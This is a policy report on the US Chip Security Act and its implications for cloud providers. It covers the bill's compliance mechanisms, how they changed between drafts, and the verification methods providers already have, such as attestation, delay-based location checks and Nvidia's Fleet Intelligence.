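# Cloud Providers' Interests in Mandated AI Chip Security Features

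## What would a chip security mandate require, and of whom?

A chip security mandate legally requires exported artificial intelligence (AI) chips to have, or be covered by, a mechanism that guards against diversion or misuse. Diversion means moving a lawfully exported chip to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow. The United States has no such mandate yet, but in early December 2026 Congress was close to passing one, the Chip Security Act, as part of the annual defense bill.

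Cloud companies have a stake in a chip security mandate because they run so many of the chips, often outside the United States. The biggest, called hyperscalers, rent out computing power from very large data centers worldwide. In this report, the hyperscalers are Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Neoclouds, such as the American company CoreWeave and the Dutch company Nebius, are newer, smaller companies that mainly rent out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Both groups buy heavily from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips.

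The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and later extended the rules to other countries. Whether the rules cover a chip depends mainly on its computing power. BIS measures this as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers in each operation. The rules of October 2023 set the main threshold at 4,800. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs.

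A company that wants to ship a controlled chip to a restricted destination applies to BIS for a license. It cannot presume approval, according to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for the bill, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The controls cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, in which a chip gets a new user or use without crossing a border. They have mostly not covered remote access, in which someone uses a chip's computing power over a network without ever possessing the chip. But Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* describes a Commerce rule, effective November 19, 2026, that requires a license for some chip shipments if the foreign data center receiving them provides a large amount of computing power to firms with headquarters in China or certain other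 countries.

Smuggling is hard to measure, and prosecutions show only the minimum amount. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, cites a March 2026 case involving an alleged plot to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 each, which looks more like the price of a server than of a single chip. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, in The Business Times, reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on December 1, 2026 that some of the company's chips had ended up in China. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

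### Covered chips and the duty to verify

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsors the Chip Security Act in the House. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered to the House defense bill, is a full recent version of the act, dated June 28, 2026. Negotiators had not released the final wording by December 4, when people familiar with the talks told Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, that the chip bills had changed little.

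The June text defines covered products by export classification, the code that US rules give to each controlled item. The codes are 3A090 for advanced chips, 4A090 for computers that contain them, and a group ending in ".z" for equipment that meets the AI chip criteria but is listed under another heading, such as encryption. The definition also covers functionally equivalent items. The Secretary of Commerce must keep adjusting it so that it covers only products for data centers. It excludes gaming cards, ordinary central processors, and chips that route network traffic. It also excludes every chip inside the United States, so the mandate would not apply to a cloud company's American data centers.

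The definition isn't limited to Nvidia's chips. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own AI chips, and any that meet the criteria would need a mechanism once they went to a data center abroad.

Within one year, the Secretary must carry out the central duty of requiring a chip security mechanism on covered products that move to or within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether a product has gone illegally to a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary names. This requires less than verifying the chip's location. If a license names a data center in Malaysia and the chips turn up in Thailand, that is diversion under ordinary export law. A mechanism could miss it and still meet the June standard, unless the Secretary had named Thailand as a destination of concern.

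What counts as a mechanism is broad, and the listed options are alternatives:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic statements by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity the Secretary considers reliable that all covered chips are accounted for;
- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted server;
- any other method, or combination, that gives the Secretary "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

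The second option is operator certification, in which a company makes a statement about its whole stock of chips. The June text calls this "attestation", but it differs from remote attestation, in which a device itself produces a signed statement. Under this option, the company must keep continuous and secure control of the chips, through operation and repair, until disposal.

Eastland describes the bill as requiring a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism, so a company could comply without any chip reporting its location. Press accounts often call it a location-tracking law, which is only partly right. It is unclear whether inventory monitoring would be enough to stop smugglers. In one case the Washington Examiner recounts, the defendants allegedly staged dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels between machines, tricks that would be aimed at someone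 checking inventory in person.

The Secretary therefore has a good deal of discretion, which three phrases in the June text define. Mechanisms may vary "by geographical region and by party", so Commerce could accept a yearly statement from Microsoft in Ireland and demand location checks from a small cloud company in Southeast Asia. They must rely on techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law, which favors audits, paperwork and existing software over anything still in a laboratory. They must also be consistent with recommendations that the Secretary sends to Congress beforehand, so Commerce would in effect set the limits of its own rule.

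It is less clear whether the mandate would cover chips already abroad. The original 2025 bill required the mechanism "before" a chip moved, but the June text drops that word and refers to any product "that is exported". The natural reading is still that the requirement applies to new movements, so a rack already running in Frankfurt would be covered only if it moved or changed hands. Commerce would have to settle this in its regulations.

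### Reports, further study and kill switches

The reporting duty has changed more than any other part of the bill. *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, preserves the bill as introduced. That version required anyone with a license or other export authorization to report promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with.

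Under Huizenga's June 2026 text, Commerce *may* include a reporting requirement in its final rule, and the trigger is different. A report would be due whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. Evidence of tampering counts as such a failure. Data center operators might never face this duty, and a chip with the wrong user in a permitted country would no longer trigger it. But if Commerce imposes it, a chip's failure to respond would be reportable once that time ran out, even if nobody suspected theft. If a network fault cut off a cluster, for example, the time allowed for checks and repairs would begin.

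The June text also weakens the study of further mechanisms. The 2025 bill ordered Commerce to examine workload verification (checks on what a chip is computing, or for whom) and ways to alter the functions of illicitly acquired chips. If the Secretary judged further mechanisms appropriate, Commerce had to require them within two years of the study. The June text names neither method and makes the later requirement optional. Still, the study must cover "any other method" the Secretary considers appropriate against unauthorized use or access, and an earlier assessment, due within 210 days, must look for ways to verify whether someone has illegally diverted *or accessed* a chip. Workload verification could return under either provision, but for now the binding duty covers only diversion.

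The Secretary's reports must also include any recommendations for more flexible export controls on chips with security mechanisms. Cloud companies could benefit from such changes, but they cannot count on easier licenses in return for compliance because the recommendations would not be binding.

A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing makes a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The June text has a clause on both, under which nothing in the bill directs the Secretary of Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality or that meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. The same list of provisions preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export law. The clause would therefore not prohibit a future Secretary from requiring kill switches under authority claimed from another source. Likewise, nothing in the bill directs the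 Secretary to require a form of location verification that needs physical changes to the hardware.

The Secretary of Commerce may also waive any requirement after finding that the mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that Commerce's other powers have failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the mandate. All three findings are required, so cost alone would not justify a waiver. The Secretary must also give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

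### Who would have to comply

The June text does not say which company must supply the mechanism. Its main duty falls on the Secretary, who must "require" that products have one. Huizenga leaves it to the rulemaking to clarify "the categories of persons subject to this requirement". Four roles are involved, and a cloud company can hold any of them.

**The chip designer** creates the product and controls its firmware, the low-level software built into it. If Commerce chose location checks, a designer such as Nvidia would have to make them possible. The requirement doesn't cover a company that only fabricates chips to somebody else's design, as Taiwan's TSMC does. A designer can also pass the work on by contract, as Nvidia has begun to do. According to Eastland, Nvidia announced on November 30 that neocloud customers outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which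 can track processors' locations for US government audits, so those customers may be tracked before any law requires it.

**The exporter** sends the chip abroad. This is often a server maker, such as Dell or Super Micro, which builds Nvidia's chips into complete machines. But when Amazon ships its own servers from the United States to a subsidiary's data center overseas, Amazon is the exporter.

**The license holder** is the company to which BIS has granted permission. It may be the exporter or someone else in the chain, and some shipments need no individual license. Commerce can require a security mechanism as a condition of a license. By convention, the Congressional Budget Office does not count such conditions as a mandate on business, because current law entitles nobody to a license. A company that needs the license must still meet them.

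**The data center operator** has the chips in its racks, so it can count them, let an auditor in, and notice when one goes missing. The 2025 bill required little of operators unless they held an authorization themselves. The June text reaches them by letting BIS keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user, and demand the information for it from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution, export, physical security or oversight. That could include the landlord of a building where a cloud company rents space.

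The information duty on companies without licenses is the only part of the bill that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) classes as a private-sector mandate. CBO expects those companies to have the information readily available and puts the cost below the legal threshold of $214 million. It also expects BIS to need about ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Ten people cannot inspect the world's data centers while also writing regulations and processing licenses, so Commerce will depend heavily on what companies tell it, whatever mechanism it picks.

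A hyperscaler may hold all four roles. Google designs its own AI chips, can export them to itself, can hold the license, and operates the data centers that receive them. A neocloud is always an operator, sometimes a license holder, and seldom a designer. A company that controls the whole chain can choose how to show that its chips are accounted for, and an American one can offer Commerce an operator certification. A neocloud must use its supplier's firmware, and one headquartered abroad can certify its own stock only if the Secretary judges it reliable.

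The June text of the bill does not define "end-user". For a chip in a cloud data center, the term could mean the operator or the customer who rents the chip. BIS's record would be an inventory of hardware if it means the operator, but would start to look like a list of the cloud's users if it means the customer, which would be far more sensitive for a provider to hand over.

### From the May 2025 bill to the December 2026 defense package

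Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate bill on May 8, 2025 (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries*, 2025). Huizenga's House version followed on May 15, with backing from both parties.

Two months later, a marked-up draft substitute dated July 15, 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced the menu of mechanisms, doubled the deadline to a year, and added audits, company certifications, and the kill-switch clause. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft from late August, kept most of these provisions for that year's defense bill. The amendment did not become law. The table compares the 2025 wording with the June 2026 text.

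| Provision | Bill of May 2025 | Drafts of July and August 2025 | Text of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Purpose of the mechanism | Location verification | Location verification, with audits and company certifications among the options | Verification that nobody has diverted the chip to a destination of concern, with similar options |
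| Reports of diversion or tampering | Mandatory for license holders | Mandatory for license holders | At Commerce's discretion, after a failed check |
| Further mechanisms after the study | Mandatory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Mandatory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional |
| Kill switches | No clause | No instruction to require them | No instruction to require them |
| Who must supply data for BIS's record | License holders | License holders | Anyone involved from design to physical security |

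Over thirteen months, the drafters gave companies more ways to comply, gave Commerce more discretion, and expanded the set of companies that BIS can question. Together, these changes do little harm to an operator that keeps good records.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, which gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee version still included a range of possible mechanisms, and the Congressional Budget Office's summary mentions on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers.

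The defense bill offered a surer route than a separate vote, but still a difficult one. The House passed its version on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. By Kasanmascheff's account, that version had no comparable chip provisions, so Huizenga's June amendment had evidently not made it in. In the Senate, the chip security bill was included in the manager's amendment, the package of changes that a bill's leaders assemble, according to a July 15 news item reposted by Senator Jim Banks's office. The amendment also included two companion measures, the AI Overwatch Act, on congressional oversight of chip sales, and the Match Act, on chipmaking equipment. But the day before that news item, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the defense bill over the war with Iran and the package's cost.

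Pressure on Nvidia over its export compliance revived the effort in November. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported on November 11 that sponsors from both parties were calling for all three measures to be in the final package, and that the Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

On Thursday, December 3, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last sign-off on including the three bills in the defense package, Eastland reported the next day. House and Senate leaders had already agreed. As of December 5, 2026, the Chip Security Act is in the negotiated package but is not law. The House and Senate still have to pass the package and the president has to sign it, though Congress has passed a defense bill every year for the last half century.

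If the June deadlines survive and the president signs the bill on, say, December 20, Commerce would have to send Congress its recommended mechanisms by July 18, 2027, publish a proposed rule by September 16, and issue the final rule by December 20, 2027.

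## What do cloud providers already verify in their data centers abroad?

The June text of the Chip Security Act limits the Commerce Department to techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law, so whatever cloud companies can already show about their chips will shape the rule. The hyperscalers count their hardware, monitor it around the clock, control who touches it, and let customers check that a rented machine is running the right software. But they built these systems to run a business and reassure customers, and much of the evidence the systems provide rests on the operator's word. A regulator trying to catch diversion needs evidence that is independent of the operator.

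### Inventories, telemetry and locked doors

Cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon would keep track of their chips even if export controls didn't exist, because they can't operate without an inventory. Customers choose a region when they rent a machine, sometimes because the law requires their data to stay in a particular country, and the provider's software has to track which servers in that region are free. Technicians need to find the rack that holds a failed chip. Accountants depreciate each server, and one with eight high-end GPUs costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

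Operators can also check chips live through telemetry, the stream of readings that a running machine sends out, and soon know if a chip drops off the network. Operators of Nvidia chips can already collect telemetry with Data Center GPU Manager, a diagnostic tool that runs locally. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, notes that the tool has no central display and usually needs custom integration, which is a small job for a hyperscaler and a bigger one for a neocloud with a few dozen engineers. Telemetry covers only running machines, so it doesn't include spare chips on a shelf.

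Microsoft, Google and Amazon all publicly describe the physical security of their data centers, including fences, guards, cameras, identity checks and tight limits on who may enter the server floor. They also pay outside auditors to test these controls against standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2. The audits are evidence that a company follows its own procedures, but the auditors mostly check samples of records, and they don't count the GPUs.

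Even well-run data centers remove chips from their racks for repair, return or disposal. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips per year. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 chips would remove about 450 a year. Under the June text, a company that certifies its own stock must keep control of chips through repair, return and disposal, so its repair log matters as much as its list of installed chips.

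BIS sees little of this. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the agency's license applications and export filings record cumulative shipments, not what is at a site today, and that its general recordkeeping rule doesn't require inventory logs. Only preapproved operators, called data center validated end users, must keep such logs and report twice a year. BIS therefore has a model for collecting the information but hasn't applied it to all operators.

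### How a chip proves its identity

An inventory is only as reliable as the people and software that maintain it. With remote attestation, the device itself supplies evidence that someone far away can check. The process has four steps:

1. **The key.** The manufacturer gives each chip a unique private key and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The chip uses the private key to sign messages without revealing it, and anyone with the certificate can confirm which chip signed.
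2. **The measurement.** The chip computes short digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings. Changing the firmware even slightly produces a different fingerprint.
3. **The signature.** The chip signs the measurements. The request normally includes a random number, which the chip signs too, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.
4. **The verifier.** A separate service checks the signature, compares the measurements with the expected values and reports whether they match.

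In Nvidia's version, the GPU signs the measurements using certificates that lead back to Nvidia, and software on the server collects them and sends them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. According to Nvidia's May 2026 post introducing its Fleet Intelligence monitoring service, the attestation service compares the measurements with reference files that Nvidia produces with each build of the GPU's startup firmware, and returns a pass or fail. Fleet Intelligence runs this check daily or on demand.

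A pass means the chip is genuine and its firmware is what Nvidia expects. It doesn't show where the chip is, because such a chip would pass in either Frankfurt or Shanghai.

The big cloud providers also offer attestation, mainly for confidential computing, in which the hardware shields a customer's data even from the provider's own staff. *Cloud Runtime Assurance & TEE Attestations*, from the Ethereum research group Flashbots, names two of these systems, Microsoft Azure Attestation and Google Cloud's vTPM. Azure's service checks evidence from a customer's protected machine and issues a signed token that other software can rely on. Google's vTPM, a software version of the security chip in an ordinary laptop, records what a rented machine loads at startup. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has an equivalent for Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated compartments inside a rented machine. AWS signs a document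 listing fingerprints of the code that the customer loaded into the enclave.

Confidential computing first covered processors and memory, and Nvidia extended it to its data center GPUs with the H100. In April 2025 the security firm CENSUS published *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, which evaluates whether attestation works consistently across an Intel processor and an H100 inside one protected machine on Google Cloud. This matters because a customer who can verify the processor but not the GPU can't be sure what the GPU is doing with the data.

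Hyperscalers sell attestation as a feature, and a customer who wants it can check the machine they have rented. That is very different from a list, signed by the chips themselves, of everything in the building, so the premise that hyperscalers run attested facilities is about half right. Ordinary customers get only a model name and a region and can't inspect the physical chip, as Alpay and Alpay (2026) observe in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*.

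The forum post *Flashbots attestation verification now supports Google Cloud 'provenance checks'* explains that attestation's protections generally don't cover attacks by someone with physical access to the server, so a customer also has to trust the hosting company. It adds that customers find it surprisingly hard to confirm who is hosting their machine. A bank renting from Google can reasonably trust its host, but an export official is examining the host itself. The official may also trust Google, but probably not a cloud company that opened last year and has an unclear owner, so the evidence is strongest for the companies that worry regulators least.

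Researchers are looking for ways to identify a chip without relying on a stored key. Alpay and Alpay measure how long different parts of a GPU take to reach different regions of its memory. The pattern of these times differs from chip to chip, and on an RTX 5090, a gaming card, it stayed stable through six hours at full load. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Neither result shows that such methods would work on a fleet of 100,000 chips, some of them old and running hot.

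### Measuring location by delay

Satellite positioning works poorly for data centers because the signals often can't get through the walls and are easy to fake. The leading alternative relies on the speed of light, which limits messages over optical fiber to about 200 km per millisecond.

Suppose a trusted reference server, called a landmark, sends a message to a chip, and the chip's signed reply arrives 4 milliseconds after the message left. The signal traveled there and back, so the one-way trip took about 2 milliseconds. Light in fiber covers 400 km in that time, so the chip is within 400 km of the landmark. In general:

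maximum distance in km = 200 × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

The result is the chip's maximum possible distance from the landmark. The chip is usually much closer, because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delay. Repeating the measurement from several landmarks gives overlapping circles, and the chip must be in the area they share.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), works through an example with real network data. A message between data centers in Tokyo and Osaka takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, which places a chip in Tokyo within 933 km of Osaka. The cities are only about 400 km apart, so the estimate is loose, but it rules out China. A message from Shanghai to Osaka takes 24.24 milliseconds, which places a chip in Shanghai within 4,848 km of Osaka. That area includes all of Japan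 and a large part of China, so an official would have to investigate further.

A fast reply can show that a chip is where it should be, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is somewhere else. IAPS gives an average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai of about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. For 356 milliseconds, the formula gives a maximum distance of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so that measurement doesn't rule out any location.

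The precision a regulator needs depends on how far the data center is from China. Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, is about 1,900 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. With a landmark in Johor, any round trip under about 19 milliseconds would show that a chip isn't in China, and a chip in a local data center should easily respond within that time. Taipei is less than 200 km from the Chinese mainland, so a round trip from a landmark there would have to take under 2 milliseconds to show the same thing. IAPS therefore suggests several landmarks each for regions such as Western Europe and South America, and many more in East Asia.

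This fits the June text rather well, since the bill covers only whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern. If Commerce adopts the optional reporting duty, a company with good connections to nearby landmarks would seldom have a failed check to report, while one in a region with roundabout internet routes might have many without having done anything wrong.

The method has worked on real hardware at least once. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025), which supports the bill, describes a prototype that a small team of engineers built in a few weeks from off-the-shelf software and demonstrated on an H100. The foundation puts the median accuracy of delay-based methods at about 60 miles (100 km). Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary. The demonstration shows that the chip has the necessary parts, which had been disputed, but not how many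 false alarms a company would get from checking a million chips every week.

The cost of location verification looks small on any published estimate. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Avellar and Grunewald give the same annual range and add less than $1 million for firmware. The earlier IAPS paper gave a lower estimate of several dozen landmarks at $2,000 to $6,500 a year each. The highest figure, $12.5 million, is about 7% of the $170 million of hardware in the March 2026 smuggling case. These figures leave out what operators would spend on opening their networks to the landmarks and investigating failed checks.

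The landmarks could be cloud servers. Transformer notes that the H100 demonstration used Google Cloud Run, a service for running small programs, and Mulligan (2025), in *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, also suggests renting servers from cloud providers. Renting would save money and bring the hyperscalers a little new business. But Google's servers might then be used to verify the location of Google's own chips, so a regulator would want landmarks from more than one company.

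Delay checks can't locate a chip that is still in a container or a warehouse, as Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge, because a chip can answer only when it has power and a network connection. Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens in transit. A chip diverted on the way would never answer from its approved site, but someone would notice it was overdue only if they had a record of which chips should have arrived and when.

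### What Fleet Intelligence collects and who receives it

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is the closest thing to a ready-made system for this job, and Nvidia now requires neoclouds outside the United States to use it. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves, and stressed that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology or kill switches. In May 2026, the company made the software available to everyone for free.

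The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads the GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed, memory, workload level and error codes. It also collects data on the server's processor, disks, network and software versions, including drivers. These readings show how heavily a chip is being used but don't identify the computation it is running. According to its documentation, Nvidia's open-source agent uses less than 1% of a processor's capacity and can't change the system (Nvidia 2026).

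By default, the data goes to an Nvidia-hosted service, which the operator logs in to view. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes a dashboard of all enrolled machines, an inventory report that the operator can download as a spreadsheet, and a standard retention period of 365 days. Nvidia also gathers anonymous data on faults to help predict failures. Regulators aren't listed as recipients and would get information through the operator or Nvidia. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* says the new requirement is meant to supply location information for US government audits. The agent can also write its data to local files, so an operator who was free to choose could use it without sending Nvidia anything.

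It is less clear what the service proves about location. The dashboard groups servers into "compute zones", which can stand for data centers, states or countries. According to Nvidia's *Inventory* page, the operator should supply the zone when enrolling a server, and a server without one appears as "Unassigned". If someone enters the wrong zone, the dashboard will show it.

Nvidia may have better location information than the label. In December 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* relayed a Reuters report that the software could also time messages between customers' systems and Nvidia's servers, locating a GPU about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation. Nvidia hadn't formally confirmed this at the time, but Avellar and Grunewald say it has since confirmed that it is developing such a system, which will reportedly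 appear first on its Blackwell chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, the company called Fleet Intelligence a secure tool for verifying the location and identity of products. Earlier that month, however, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported, citing Bloomberg, that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every user. For now, "verifying the location" could mean anything from a timed, signed reply to a field that the operator filled in, and Commerce would have to find out which before accepting it as a mechanism.

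The service's coverage is also limited. By Nvidia's count, it monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, but Nvidia wrote in a May post that the company runs hundreds of thousands in its DGX Cloud alone. The attestation feature works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Owners of H100s, from the older Hopper generation, get the inventory and health data but not the integrity check. The still older A100 isn't on the list of supported chips, although its TPP of 4,992, based on about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, is just above the main export threshold of 4,800.

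### What a regulator would still need

A hyperscaler could probably produce a list of its overseas GPUs quickly, but BIS would be relying on the operator's own report. Nvidia's verifier helps because the operator doesn't control it, but Nvidia sold the chips and has an interest in their passing. The conflict of interest is greater when Google uses AI chips it designs itself. Google would issue the keys, run the verifier and operate the data center, so BIS would have only Google's word for a pass.

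Avellar and Grunewald compare several methods that could bring in someone else. The ratings below are theirs.

| Method | Who would check | Effectiveness | Intrusion on the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | BIS, an accredited auditor or the exporter | Low | Not invasive |
| Visiting the site | BIS or an accredited auditor | High | Invasive |
| Fixed cameras | BIS or an accredited auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup |
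| Video tour directed by the auditor | BIS or an accredited auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Recalling random chips | BIS | High | Relatively invasive |
| Timing replies to landmarks | Landmarks run by the chipmaker | High | Not invasive |

In a random recall, BIS would name a few chips by serial number, and the operator would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or similar office. A hyperscaler with spare parts and technicians on every shift could do this easily. It would be more inconvenient for a small operator with every GPU rented out, although Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could lend replacements.

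The "high" rating for landmark timing is generous because the method hasn't yet run at scale, but it would appeal to a cloud company because nobody has to enter the building. The "accredited auditor" in four of the rows doesn't exist yet, since the United States has no accreditation system for export auditors, and BIS lacks the staff to make the visits itself. Nvidia says it checks customers' sites after shipment, which is useful, but again the seller is doing the checking.

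Avellar and Grunewald would combine the methods, using timing as the routine check and a video tour or a visit when something looks wrong. This would suit hyperscalers because most of their chips would pass the timing check, and inspectors would spend their time elsewhere.

Completeness is a separate problem from independence. A cloud company can tolerate small errors in its inventory for its own purposes. Suppose it has a million chips abroad and can account for 99.9% of them. The remaining 1,000 would fill 125 eight-GPU servers. Nearly all of them would turn out to be in repair, in storage or recorded incorrectly, but the company would still have to find them before it could honestly certify that every covered chip was accounted for. Attestation can't close the gap on its own, because a chip that is switched off, boxed up or too old for the service doesn't respond. An auditor has to combine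 the signed responses with delivery, repair and disposal records, then check in person for any chips still unaccounted for.

Cloud companies lease a good deal of their space, and the evidence gets weaker again at sites they don't run themselves. In the simplest arrangement, a landlord supplies the building, power and cooling, and the cloud company keeps its servers in locked rooms that its own staff control. The cloud company still has custody, meaning continuous physical and operational control, but the evidence now depends partly on the landlord's guards and entry logs.

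A data center landlord can be a useful check on a tenant because it sees what goes in and out and can end the lease. Tom's Hardware reports that a landlord ended its contract with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company under scrutiny for possible chip diversion. But a landlord would not normally know the serial numbers of the chips in a tenant's servers.

Chips are harder to verify at sites run by partners. In 2025 Microsoft agreed to rent AI computing capacity in Narvik, in northern Norway, from a venture between the British neocloud Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker. Oracle sells a version of its cloud called Alloy that partners operate themselves. In these arrangements, the American company's name may be on the service while another company's technicians handle the chips. Microsoft or Oracle could require a partner to share its inventory, run attestation and admit auditors, but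 it would still be relying on the partner's controls. To certify those chips itself, a hyperscaler would have to show that its contract with the partner amounts to custody. Otherwise the partner would have to satisfy the Commerce Department.

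## How do US rules treat chips that American companies keep under their own control?

US export rules and bills can ease the burden on a cloud company based on where it is headquartered and whether it keeps custody of its chips. An American company doesn't always have custody of the chips it uses. Microsoft, for example, rents capacity at a site in Norway where a partner runs the hardware. An exemption based only on headquarters is therefore much easier to use than one that also requires custody. The exemption in force since November 2026 depends almost entirely on headquarters.

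### Operator certification in the Chip Security Act

The July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act was the first version to treat an American company's custody of its chips as a security mechanism in its own right. The House Rules Committee text offered operator certification only to US-headquartered entities and their subsidiaries. The Secretary of Commerce first had to determine that the company "verifiably certifies" that it controls and operates the chips continuously and securely enough. "Verifiably" implies evidence that someone else could check, such as delivery records and repair logs, so an executive's signature probably wouldn't be enough.

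Certification did not fit well into that draft because the main duty still required mechanisms that "implement location verification", and a company can truthfully say it has all its chips without locating any particular one. The June 2026 text fixed this by dropping the location requirement.

In June, Huizenga also opened certification to foreign companies that the Secretary considers reliable, and extended the custody condition to repair and disposal. Repairs meet the condition only if the certified company does them itself or directly supervises them. A chip returned to Nvidia under warranty would seem to fall outside the promise of control, although the certified company would still have to account for it.

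The wording is unclear for foreign companies because the custody condition mentions only the US-headquartered entity and its subsidiaries. Read literally, this could mean that a reliable foreign company can certify its chips without proving custody, which would be strange. It could also mean that a foreign company can certify only chips that an American company controls. Commerce would probably apply the custody condition to everyone, but Nebius can't plan on that until there is a regulation.

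The June text doesn't define "headquartered" or "subsidiary" either. A wholly owned Irish subsidiary of Microsoft clearly qualifies, but a data center venture half owned by an American company might not.

The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 almost certainly kept certification. The Congressional Budget Office's summary mentions legal attestations. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blogger's critique of that version, counts about four mechanisms, any one of which would satisfy the bill. In mid-November, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) still listed company attestations as a way to comply, alongside inspections and location signals.

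The final defense bill is harder to judge without its wording. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* lists inventory monitoring as one way to comply. Operator certification is a kind of inventory monitoring, so the bill probably includes some form of certification. It's less certain that the bill still singles out US-headquartered companies.

Rehman's main complaint about the committee version is that its on-site inspections need only be "periodic". An operator that knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating hardware first, which is why nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits. The June text also describes certification as "periodic", without setting an interval. If Commerce accepted a yearly statement, a chip that disappeared a week after one statement could be missing for 51 weeks before the next was due. The committee version required a rule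 on reporting failed checks, but the June text made that rule optional. Under certification, a failed check would presumably be a chip that the company couldn't find.

A hyperscaler would have no right to certify its own chips, because Commerce could still require location checks in a country where it saw a high risk of diversion. Certification also would not change license requirements, so a company that needs a license to send chips to Saudi Arabia would still need one, however good its records were.

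### Validated end users and the AI Diffusion Rule

A separate set of rules has eased licensing requirements. In October 2024, BIS created an authorization for data center validated end users, according to *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Gibson Dunn. BIS would vet an operator and its site once, and suppliers could then ship chips there without getting a license each time. The program was for destinations that raised no national security or foreign policy concerns. Operators didn't need an American parent company to apply.

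Approval required a data center to keep inventory logs and file reports twice a year, so BIS would have known more about an approved site in the Gulf than about most hyperscaler sites in Europe.

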